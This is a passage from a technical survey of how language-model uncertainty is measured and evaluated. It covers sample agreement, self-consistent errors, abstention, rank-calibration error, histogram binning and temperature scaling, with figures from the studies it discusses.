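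A developer can detect this by holding back some pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did. In the first case, the strengths predict that Australia would beat Palau in 80% of comparisons, but it wins only 33%. A few large errors would show which items don't fit. If the errors are widespread, the strengths are a poor summary, and the developer would do better to report the comparisons themselves.

The third difficulty is that an average strength may not match any of the model's orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest American city, 41st in its most common fitted ordering and third in two others, which together made up 41% of the mixture. A single strength would put Denver between these positions, perhaps close to its true rank, and would hide how rarely the model's replies place it there. None of the four tasks asked models how confident they were, so we don't know how often a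 question's position would vary like this when models rank questions by confidence.

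## Whether agreement between samples means the answer is right

Training can make a model's answers match across languages without making them more accurate. Repeated samples in one language may likewise agree without being right. Every agreement measure assumes that a right answer resembles the model's other answers more than a wrong one does. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turned this assumption into three statements and tested each one in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*.

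### Three versions of the consistency hypothesis

Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between samples $j$ and $k$ for the same question. Each version holds if its average similarity for right answers, $\mu^C$, is higher than its average for wrong answers, $\mu^I$.

| Version | In words | $\mu^C$ averages $s_{jk}$ over | $\mu^I$ averages $s_{jk}$ over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | A right answer is more like the other right answers than a wrong answer is | $j$ right, $k$ right | $j$ wrong, $k$ right |
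| Sim-Separate | Right answers are more like each other than wrong answers are | $j$ right, $k$ right | $j$ wrong, $k$ wrong |
| Sim-Any | A right answer is more like the other answers in general than a wrong answer is | $j$ right, any $k$ | $j$ wrong, any $k$ |

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia, and any two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise. The table gives $\mu^C-\mu^I$ when the majority answer is right and when it is wrong.

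| Version | 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 6 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 1 Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sim-Separate | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Sim-Any | 0.39 | −0.25 |

Only Sim-Any fails when the majority is wrong. It is also the only version a developer can use in practice, since the other two require knowing which answers are right.

Xiao and colleagues tested each version at the 5% significance level with a one-sided t-test, which checks whether $\mu^C$ exceeds $\mu^I$ by more than chance would explain. A single question often provides too little data, so they also pooled similarities from random groups of questions and counted the groups that passed.

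The experiments used eight datasets. CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions test question answering, CNN/DailyMail and XSum test summarization, and Spider, Spider-Realistic and BIRD test translating requests into database queries. Two models did each task and gave 30 answers per item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5.

All three versions of the hypothesis held on average for every dataset and model, and Sim-Correct had the largest differences. The hypothesis was weakest for summaries, probably because good summaries of one article can differ. Results were less uniform for small groups. On Natural Questions, 60% of groups of five or six questions passed the Sim-Any test, while on Spider, 80% of groups of about four questions passed.

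These results may overstate how well agreement works on a single question. The t-test treats the pairs as independent, although each sample belongs to 29 of them. Pooling also mixes easy and hard questions, so a group can pass the test even if right and wrong answers to the same question are equally similar to the other samples. Mixing temperatures probably also increases the difference, because high temperatures make answers more varied and more often wrong. Xiao and colleagues found a smaller difference when they sampled only at temperature 0.25.

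The confidence measure derived from Sim-Any scores an answer by its average similarity to all the other samples, using an arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. The arithmetic version is the degree measure of Lin and colleagues. The geometric and harmonic means fall further when a few samples are very different from the answer. On CoQA, both had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the arithmetic mean and 0.75 for average token probability. The corresponding figures were 0.76, 0.74 and 0.62 on Spider, and 0.80, 0.80 and 0.74 on TriviaQA.

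The paper also lists AUROCs of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.20 for Lin and colleagues' eccentricity score. Values so far below chance suggest that the program used an uncertainty score as a confidence score. Reversing the sign would give 0.82, 0.69 and 0.80, so the new measure's advantage over earlier agreement measures is small.

### Which summary of the samples is best calibrated

Lyu and colleagues compared three measures, the agreement rate, the entropy-based score and the first–second distance, on eleven models. They sampled 40 answers to each question in nine datasets covering school mathematics, questions that need several facts, planning, and family relationships. They evaluated each measure with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence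 of 0.5 gives 0.25.

| Model | Agreement rate | Entropy-based | First–second distance | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.232 | 0.241 | 0.235 | 0.474 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |

The other methods were token probability for LLaMA, stated confidence for the two GPT models, and both of these plus a true-or-false self-check for Codex. For every model in the table except Codex, the three agreement measures beat these methods by much more than the agreement measures differed from each other. For Codex, the entropy-based score was only 0.004 better than the self-check.

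Lyu and colleagues recommend the agreement rate for most models. For models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, they recommend the first–second distance or entropy. The first–second distance cannot exceed the agreement rate, so it may help simply by lowering the confidence of overconfident models. The evidence for this advice is thin because the study included only one pair of models that differed in that training alone.

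Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the scores worse. The agreement rate's Brier score rose from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral 7B and from 0.202 to 0.239 for OLMo 7B. Larger LLaMA models had better scores, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so this doesn't show that their confidence was more informative.

Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, three to five samples gave a much better Brier score than one, and the improvement levelled off at 15 to 20 samples.

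### Abstaining when the samples disagree

A developer can also use agreement between samples to decide when to withhold an answer. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models 130 questions each, asking every question five times at a temperature of 0.7. They measured disagreement between the answers by their entropy, which they call answer instability.

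| Samples | Cases | Wrong majority answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Withholding every answer on which the samples disagreed would leave 81% of the questions answered and raise accuracy on them from 80.6% to 90.5%, a useful gain for five calls. But the samples agreed unanimously on the wrong answer in 40 of the 101 errors, and no agreement threshold can filter out these errors without also rejecting every unanimous right answer.

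Instability had an AUROC of 0.68 on mathematics, 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.96 on instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The 0.96 is misleading because the "answer" in each sample was a program's verdict on whether the text met the constraint, and the same check determined correctness. A developer with such a program could run it on a single response instead of measuring instability.

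Arana and colleagues also tried to repair unstable answers by asking again and requesting step-by-step reasoning. They report 92.3% accuracy after repairing only the unstable answers and 100% after repairing all answers. The lower figure is the accuracy that would result if every repair succeeded and only the 40 unanimous errors remained. GPT-4o-mini began with 60% accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so a perfect repair rate is hard to believe without a separate check of the repaired answers.

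### The same wrong answer every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They counted these errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, for Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

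The researchers then tested several detectors on four models, using either self-consistent or inconsistent errors as the wrong answers. The table shows the AUROCs averaged over the models and both datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
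| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probes of two models' internal states | 0.86 | 0.94 |

A probe is a small classifier, trained here on answers already marked right or wrong. Semantic entropy scores below chance because of how the researchers chose the errors. If all the wrong answers have zero entropy and a share $r$ of the right answers have entropy above zero, the AUROC is $(1-r)/2$. An average of 0.46 would mean that about 8% of right answers showed some disagreement.

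The number of errors that count as self-consistent also depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all contain it 59% of the time, but 15 samples will all contain it only 21% of the time. Some of the 40 unanimous errors that Arana and colleagues found would probably not have been unanimous with more samples. But if a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, 15 samples will still all contain it 86% of the time.

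High agreement between samples can be a very unreliable sign of a correct answer on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with about the same overall accuracy, reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those.

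Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Some GPQA answer keys may be wrong, which would inflate the error rate.

Reasoning before answering makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters were identical. For a question with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples match is

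$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If three wrong answers are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne", $C$ is 0.5. When answers must match exactly, $C$ is the same as the $\mu^I$ of Sim-Separate, so a higher $C$ weakens the exact-match version of the hypothesis.

Reasoning raised $C$ in all ten pairings of model size and dataset, typically by 0.13. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On mathematics problems like those in MATH, majority voting was about as useful with reasoning as without it, relative to the room left for improvement.

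Samples can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model tends to give that answer to the question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated these tendencies from separate runs, then simulated independent samples from them. For five open-weight models, the simulations reproduced nearly all of the agreement among wrong answers. More samples would therefore measure the tendency more precisely without showing that the answer was wrong.

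For GPT-4.1, preferences alone explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME competition problems. Allowing the preferences to vary from run to run was enough to explain the rest. The samples came from Ding's participants, who wrote their own prompts.

Language models sometimes give wrong answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that existing ways of reducing errors had limited effect on these high-certainty errors.

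### Asking a second model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore combined probes of two models, as in the last row of the table above. The second model only has to process the answer, so this takes less compute than drawing more samples.

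Part of the improvement comes from using a stronger model. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe of Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. A weaker second model can also help, since adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to Qwen's own probe raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses scores that don't need marked answers. One measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this score had a higher AUROC than the first model's entropy for 12 of 15 model pairs.

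Different models do share errors, however. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. This is consistent with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, which also counts questions that the second model got right. A second model helps mostly when it answers correctly.

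Choosing a model from another company may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong verdict on a claim. The rate was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, and 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them with another.

Errors shared by every model are rarer in larger panels. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 GPQA problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading mistakes. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram, and adding models that make the same assumption would not fix this error.

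### A stable answer, a belief and a reliable belief

A model can give a stable answer for reasons unrelated to the question's content. Ding tested this by shuffling the options in 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. Much of its agreement on a letter therefore depended on the order of the options.

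We can say that a model believes an answer, in a limited sense, if it gives the same answer when the wording or order changes and when someone asks it to reconsider. This requires more than a stable answer, but the belief can still be false. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes wrong answers that models assigned high probability and maintained when asked to reassess.

Knowing that a belief is reliable also requires confidence that is higher when the belief is true. A model could have such confidence and never act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

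In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. This measure is closely related to agreement between samples, because the share of samples that choose an option at temperature 1 approaches that option's probability before rescaling as more samples are drawn.

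The experiment had four phases:

1. The models had to answer, which gave a measure of confidence before abstaining was possible.
2. The models could abstain by choosing a fifth option.
3. The researchers changed Gemma's internal state to make it act as if it were more or less confident.
4. The models received an explicit confidence threshold below which they should abstain.

GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of those it answered. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

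GPT-4o used this information inefficiently. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling. If that held for the test questions and the scores followed bell curves, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may partly explain this, since it warned that some questions might have no right option, although every question had one.

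In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's internal activity on high- and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while Gemma answered new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma used that confidence.

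The range is strong evidence that the researchers found an internal direction that controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence in the answer. They used the gap between the probability of the best real option and the probability of abstaining both to define high confidence and to measure how much confidence shifted. But Gemma abstained whenever the fifth option, abstaining, was the most probable, so the gap practically determines whether Gemma abstains, which is what it is meant to explain.

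In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%.

In all four models, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even after accounting for token probabilities. It was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the models acted partly on a less accurate self-assessment.

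Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that Gemma's internal state predicted its correctness better than its rescaled probabilities did. A probe of that state just before Gemma answered had an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, compared with 0.62 for the rescaled probabilities. If a model is confident in a wrong answer for the same reason that its samples agree on it, giving it the option to abstain is unlikely to prevent the error.

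## Rank-calibration, a test of whether higher uncertainty means worse answers

Most of the comparisons so far judge uncertainty measures by AUROC or ECE. In 2024, Huang and colleagues argued that such tests can be misleading and proposed rank-calibration, which checks only whether answers with higher uncertainty are worse on average. The evaluator does the ranking, using the model's answers and uncertainty scores, which can come from likelihood, entropy, agreement or a stated confidence.

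### Three faults in earlier tests

AUROC requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, but automatic marking often gives a degree of correctness. Rouge-L, a common quality score, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, and divides its length by that of the reference. To use AUROC with such a score, the evaluator picks a cut-off and counts every answer at or above it as right.

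GPT-3.5's answers to two TriviaQA questions show how a Rouge-L cut-off can misjudge correctness. Asked what provoked the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, the model answered "A soccer match", where the reference is "a football match". Asked which two musical notes have no flats, it answered "B and F", where the reference is "c and f". Each answer shares two of its three words with the reference, so both get a Rouge-L of 0.67. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts both answers and a cut-off of 0.8 rejects both, although only the first is correct.

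The cut-off can also determine which uncertainty measure looks best. On 11,322 TriviaQA questions, NLL did worse than the other measures at cut-offs below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. For example, suppose three answers have qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Measure A orders them 1, 0, 0.5 from most to least certain, and measure B orders them 0.5, 1, 0.

| Cut-off | AUROC of measure A | AUROC of measure B |
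|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

Measure A is better at finding the perfect answer and measure B at avoiding the worthless one, and nothing in the data makes one cut-off more correct than the other. The problem is worse for open-ended tasks. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write titles for 1,000 research abstracts from the Meadow dataset. Few of its titles matched the real ones exactly, so their quality varied across the whole range and the choice of cut-off mattered more.

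The second fault is that the measures use different scales, so ECE can't compare them directly. Semantic entropy, for instance, went above 100 for some TriviaQA questions.

The third objection is that tests such as selective AUC depend partly on the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues extend this objection to AUROC, but it is less convincing there because a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 however accurate the model is.

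### Comparing rank in uncertainty with rank in quality

Let $A$ be the quality of an answer and $U$ its uncertainty. The expected quality of answers with uncertainty $u$ is

$$\text{reg}(u)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid U=u]$$

A measure is rank-calibrated if this expected quality falls whenever uncertainty rises. Huang and colleagues write the condition in terms of ranks. For every value $u$,

$$P(U\le u)=P(\text{reg}(U)\ge \text{reg}(u))$$

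For example, an answer at the edge of the most certain 10% should also be at the edge of the top 10% by expected quality. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two sides:

$$\text{RCE}=\mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big|P(\text{reg}(U')\ge\text{reg}(U))-P(U'\le U)\big|\Big]$$

Here $U'$ is the uncertainty of another answer drawn at random. RCE needs no cut-off because it uses the quality scores as they are, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the uncertainty measure because it uses only ranks. For a confidence measure, the inequality between the two scores is reversed.

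An evaluator can't observe $\text{reg}(u)$ directly, since an NLL of exactly 3.217 may occur only once. Huang and colleagues therefore sort the answers by uncertainty, divide them into $B$ bins of equal size and average within each bin. They use 20 bins. If bin $b$ has mean uncertainty $u_b$ and mean quality $q_b$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{RCE}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\frac{\#\{b'\ne b: q_{b'}\ge q_b\}}{B-1}-\frac{\#\{b'\ne b: u_{b'}\le u_b\}}{B-1}\right|$$

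Suppose four bins of rising uncertainty have mean qualities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

| Bin | Mean quality | Share of other bins with lower uncertainty | Share of other bins with higher quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average gap is 1/6, which is the estimated RCE. All of it comes from the two middle bins, which are in the wrong order.

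An indication diagram shows where such gaps occur. The bins run from lowest to highest uncertainty, and the height of each bar is the bin's rank in quality, from 0% for the worst to 100% for the best. If the measure is rank-calibrated, the tops of the bars follow a straight line from the top left to the bottom right. In the example, the bars would be 100%, 33%, 67% and 0% high, where the line is at 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. The second bar is too short, so the measure understates the uncertainty of those answers, and the third is too tall, so the measure overstates it there.

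Huang and colleagues' diagrams for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA show an RCE of 0.038 for NLL and 0.151 for eccentricity. Many of the answers that eccentricity ranked as most uncertain were good, so it was too pessimistic at that end. Ties may be part of the reason. More than 40 of the roughly 50 sample answers listed in the paper are at the 99.9th percentile of eccentricity. If every answer had a distinct value, only about a dozen of the 11,322 answers could be there, so many must share almost the highest value, whatever their quality.

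RCE does not depend on how large the differences in quality are. If the two middle bins had qualities of 0.649 and 0.651 instead of 0.6 and 0.7, RCE would still be 1/6. A measure whose bins had qualities of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 would have a perfect RCE of zero. If quality is the share of right answers, and answers in the same bin count as ties, that measure's AUROC is only 0.525, compared with 0.73 for the measure with an RCE of 1/6. A low RCE means that higher uncertainty reliably goes with lower quality, but the difference in quality may be too small to help decide which answers to check.

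### How rank-calibration relates to calibration

When every answer is either right or wrong, expected quality is the chance of being right. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects rank-calibration to ordinary calibration in this case. If an uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence measure. Conversely, any strictly decreasing function turns a calibrated confidence measure into a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure.

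The proof uses $\text{reg}$ as the function. Suppose answers with an NLL of 0.5, 1 and 3 are right 90%, 70% and 20% of the time. Replacing each NLL with the matching percentage gives a calibrated confidence by definition, and the percentages fall as NLL rises because the measure is rank-calibrated. No other function would work, since a calibrated confidence must equal the accuracy at each value. Conversely, answers with a calibrated confidence of $c$ are right with probability $c$, so an uncertainty measure that reverses the order of the confidences rises as accuracy falls.

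The theorem shows that a rank-calibrated measure lacks only the right scale, but a developer still needs graded answers to find that scale.

It also applies only when the error is exactly zero. Huang and colleagues prove that otherwise RCE and ECE can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 1/2. Suppose a model's confidence varies at random between 0.49 and 0.51, and its answers are right 51% of the time at every confidence level. ECE, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, is only 0.01. But confidence has no relation to accuracy, so RCE is 0.5. Conversely, halving every value of a calibrated confidence leaves RCE at zero but makes ECE much worse.

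The proof uses ties to construct useless scores with a smaller RCE. A score unrelated to accuracy has an RCE of 0.25 if it takes only two values, each for half of the answers, and zero if it takes a single value. A model that always states 75% confidence would therefore have a perfect RCE, even though its confidence can't rank any answer above another.

The binned estimate is very different for such a model. If the program splits the tied answers between bins, every bin counts as having the highest uncertainty, and the estimate is 0.5. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on Natural Questions had an estimated RCE of 0.487 with Rouge-L, which is about what an almost constant score would get. This would fit with how many models tend to state the same few high percentages.

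A good RCE also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Halving every calibrated confidence score leaves RCE at zero, but a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.5 would then reject all of them. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues examined this problem for several common metrics in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). They call a metric decision-aligned if, for some weighting of the possible losses, it always ranks sets of predictions by how well a user would do by acting on them.

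Schneider and colleagues prove that, for simple yes-or-no decisions, neither ECE nor the area under the retention curve, a relative of selective AUC, is decision-aligned. Changing one prediction affects these metrics by an amount that depends on all the other predictions, but the cost of acting on that prediction doesn't depend on the others. RCE depends on the other predictions in the same way, so the argument appears to rule it out too, although they don't discuss it. The Brier score is decision-aligned, with equal weight on every possible balance of costs, but it requires probabilities.

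### Which measure did best

RCE figures need to be compared with the RCE of a useless score, which in theory is 0.5 if the score has no ties. In a finite sample, chance differences in quality put the bins in a random order, so the estimate from 20 bins averages 0.35 and usually falls between 0.25 and 0.45.

The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-chat with 7 billion parameters, with Rouge-L as the quality score and a sampling temperature of 1.0. Lower values in the table are better.

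| Measure | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.211 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.051 |
| Degree | 0.035 | 0.179 | 0.027 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.033 | 0.137 | 0.040 |
| Eccentricity | 0.227 | 0.304 | 0.204 |

The best measure depends on the dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the degree and eigenvalue scores performed almost equally well, and much better than NLL. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage in the prompt, NLL performed much better than both. Eccentricity ranked last on all three datasets, and on SQuAD it did no better than a useless score might.

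The results also depend on the model. For GPT-3.5, with the same quality score and temperature, NLL was best on all four datasets, with RCEs between 0.034 and 0.056. For the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, NLL had an RCE of 0.206 on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.024 for the chat version. A developer who chose NLL based on one of these models could have made a poor choice for another.

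Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between NLL and semantic entropy with two of GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers. The model correctly named Roberta Flack as the singer of two hit songs. When asked what NASA had announced on Mars, it wrongly answered "Possible signs of life"; the reference answer is "flowing water". NLL put the right answer among the most certain 5% and the wrong one among the least certain 7%. Semantic entropy ranked the right answer as more uncertain than the wrong one, at the 86th percentile against the 81st. The researchers picked these examples to match the RCE results, so the examples are not further evidence for the difference.

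These models are several generations old, so the figures are little help in choosing a measure for a current one. But they show that a ranking of measures from one model and one dataset may not hold for others.

### How stable the estimate is

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly analysed the statistics of the binned estimate. They resampled each dataset 20 times to see how much the results varied, but they give no formula for the margin of error and no rule for choosing the number of bins.

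The number of bins can greatly change the estimated RCE. Merging the four bins in the example above into two would give qualities of 0.75 and 0.5, and the estimate would fall from 1/6 to zero. With two bins of different quality, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. More bins reveal ranking errors across smaller differences in uncertainty, but each bin then holds fewer answers, so more bins end up in the wrong order by chance.

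Small samples have the same effect. For GPT-3.5, NLL had an RCE of 0.061 with a fifth of the TriviaQA questions, about 113 per bin, and 0.038 with all of them. The RCE of semantic entropy fell from 0.098 to 0.059. Huang and colleagues describe the results as fairly stable, and the order of the measures was mostly the same, but the values tend to fall as the sample grows. An RCE from the 1,000 Meadow abstracts, with 50 per bin, is therefore not directly comparable with one from TriviaQA.

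The estimate also depends on the quality score. The researchers used only automatic scores because they had no budget for human marking. Besides Rouge-L, these included METEOR, which compares wording and word order, and BERT similarity, which uses a small language model to compare meanings. For Llama-2-chat on SQuAD, the degree score had an RCE of 0.067 with BERT similarity, which is good, 0.179 with Rouge-L, and 0.292 with METEOR, which is close to the value for a useless measure. NLL ranked best with all three quality scores, so the order of the measures was more stable than their RCE values.

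Even the order of the uncertainty measures can change with the quality score. As evidence of stability, the paper cites four RCE values for NLL on TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, all between 0.037 and 0.065, but its full table of results lists those values under SQuAD. The table's TriviaQA values are 0.038 or 0.039 with three of the quality scores but 0.146 with METEOR, where the degree and eigenvalue scores did slightly better than NLL.

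### Repairing a score with histogram binning

The usual recalibration methods, such as Platt scaling, can't repair a measure with a poor RCE. They fit a steadily rising or falling curve to graded answers, which leaves the order of the answers, and therefore the RCE, unchanged.

Huang and colleagues therefore suggest histogram binning. They split the marked answers in half at random, sort one half into bins by uncertainty, and compute the mean quality in each bin. Each answer in the other half then gets its bin's mean quality as its new confidence. In the four-bin example, answers in the second bin would get 0.6 and those in the third 0.7. Answers in the third bin would then rank above those in the second, which no steadily falling curve could achieve.

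They tested this on semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.0.

| Dataset and quality score | RCE before binning | RCE after binning |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, METEOR | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| TriviaQA, Rouge-L | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| Natural Questions, Rouge-L | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| SQuAD, Rouge-L | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| Meadow, Rouge-L | 0.113 | 0.063 |

RCE fell in every case. But the correction is specific to the dataset, because the bins' mean qualities come from answers to the same kind of question. Applying bins fitted on trivia to questions about a passage might put the answers in a worse order than before.

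### Lower calibration error with worse ranking in long answers

A study from July 2026 found that binning had a cost. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, introduced SALT, a benchmark whose tasks each have a single right answer that a program can compute. The main tasks are:

- two kinds of matrix multiplication;
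- predicting the output of a Python function;
- deducing which statements in a logic problem are true or false;
- writing the complement of a DNA sequence;
- listing all the words of one category, such as colors, in a text.

The answers are long, and the program separately marks each small part, such as one entry of a matrix. The 1,748 problems contain nearly 55,000 such parts. Marking by exact match with a known answer avoids the errors of automatic quality scores. Amit and colleagues cite evidence that such errors can distort AUROC when they share a bias with the uncertainty measure. Length could be one such bias, because NLL grows with the length of an answer. If a quality score also penalizes long answers, NLL will look better than it is.

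The researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared several ways of converting raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Histogram binning gave the lowest ECE for single parts and for whole lines, but it lowered AUROC.

Choosing a raw score involved a similar trade-off. The highest token probability in a part was best for calibration by a tiny margin, while the sum of the log-probabilities, which is NLL with the sign reversed, was best for ranking. Scores from token probabilities beat stated confidence on both tests.

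Ranking was hard. Many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for separating right from wrong parts of the same answer. When the researchers pooled all the answers, whole lines were easier to rank than single parts.

Reasoning also affected calibration and ranking in opposite ways. Amit and colleagues compared models with and without a prompt to think step by step, and ordinary models with versions trained to reason. Reasoning improved the share of correct parts by 78.2% and ECE by 60.8%, in relative terms, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. In a statistical analysis, higher accuracy accounted for the better calibration, and reasoning had no significant further effect. Ranking may have worsened because reasoning removes the errors that are easiest to spot, leaving ones that look more like right answers.

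### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a gentler method of recalibration. It applies the temperature formula used in sampling to the model's final probabilities, with $T$ chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on labeled examples.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested its effect on ranking by comparing a model's accuracy with that of a perfect ordering. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions and answers only a share $c$ of them, a perfect ordering would give an accuracy of

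$$\text{best accuracy}=\begin{cases}1 & c\le a\\ a/c & c>a\end{cases}$$

A model that is right 70% of the time could thus reach 100% accuracy by answering only the 70% of questions it gets right, or 87.5% by answering those and another 10%. The gap between this ideal curve and the model's own, averaged over all values of $c$, measures how bad the ordering is. Unlike selective AUC, this average gap accounts for the model's accuracy.

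Temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged, both for image classifiers and for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Combining five separately fine-tuned copies of Gemma improved both ECE and the gap.

Temperature scaling can change the order in principle when a question has three or more options. Rabanser and Papernot give an example that, written as probabilities, is as follows:

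| | Probabilities at $T=1$ | Probabilities at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 |
| Question 2 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 | 0.43, 0.41, 0.16 |

The model is more confident about question 1 before scaling and about question 2 after it. In question 1, the leading answer loses probability to two other answers, while in question 2 it was already only slightly more probable than the only other likely answer. Such swaps can't happen with two options, and Rabanser and Papernot argue that they are too rare to matter much.

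### Why binning can help one test and harm another

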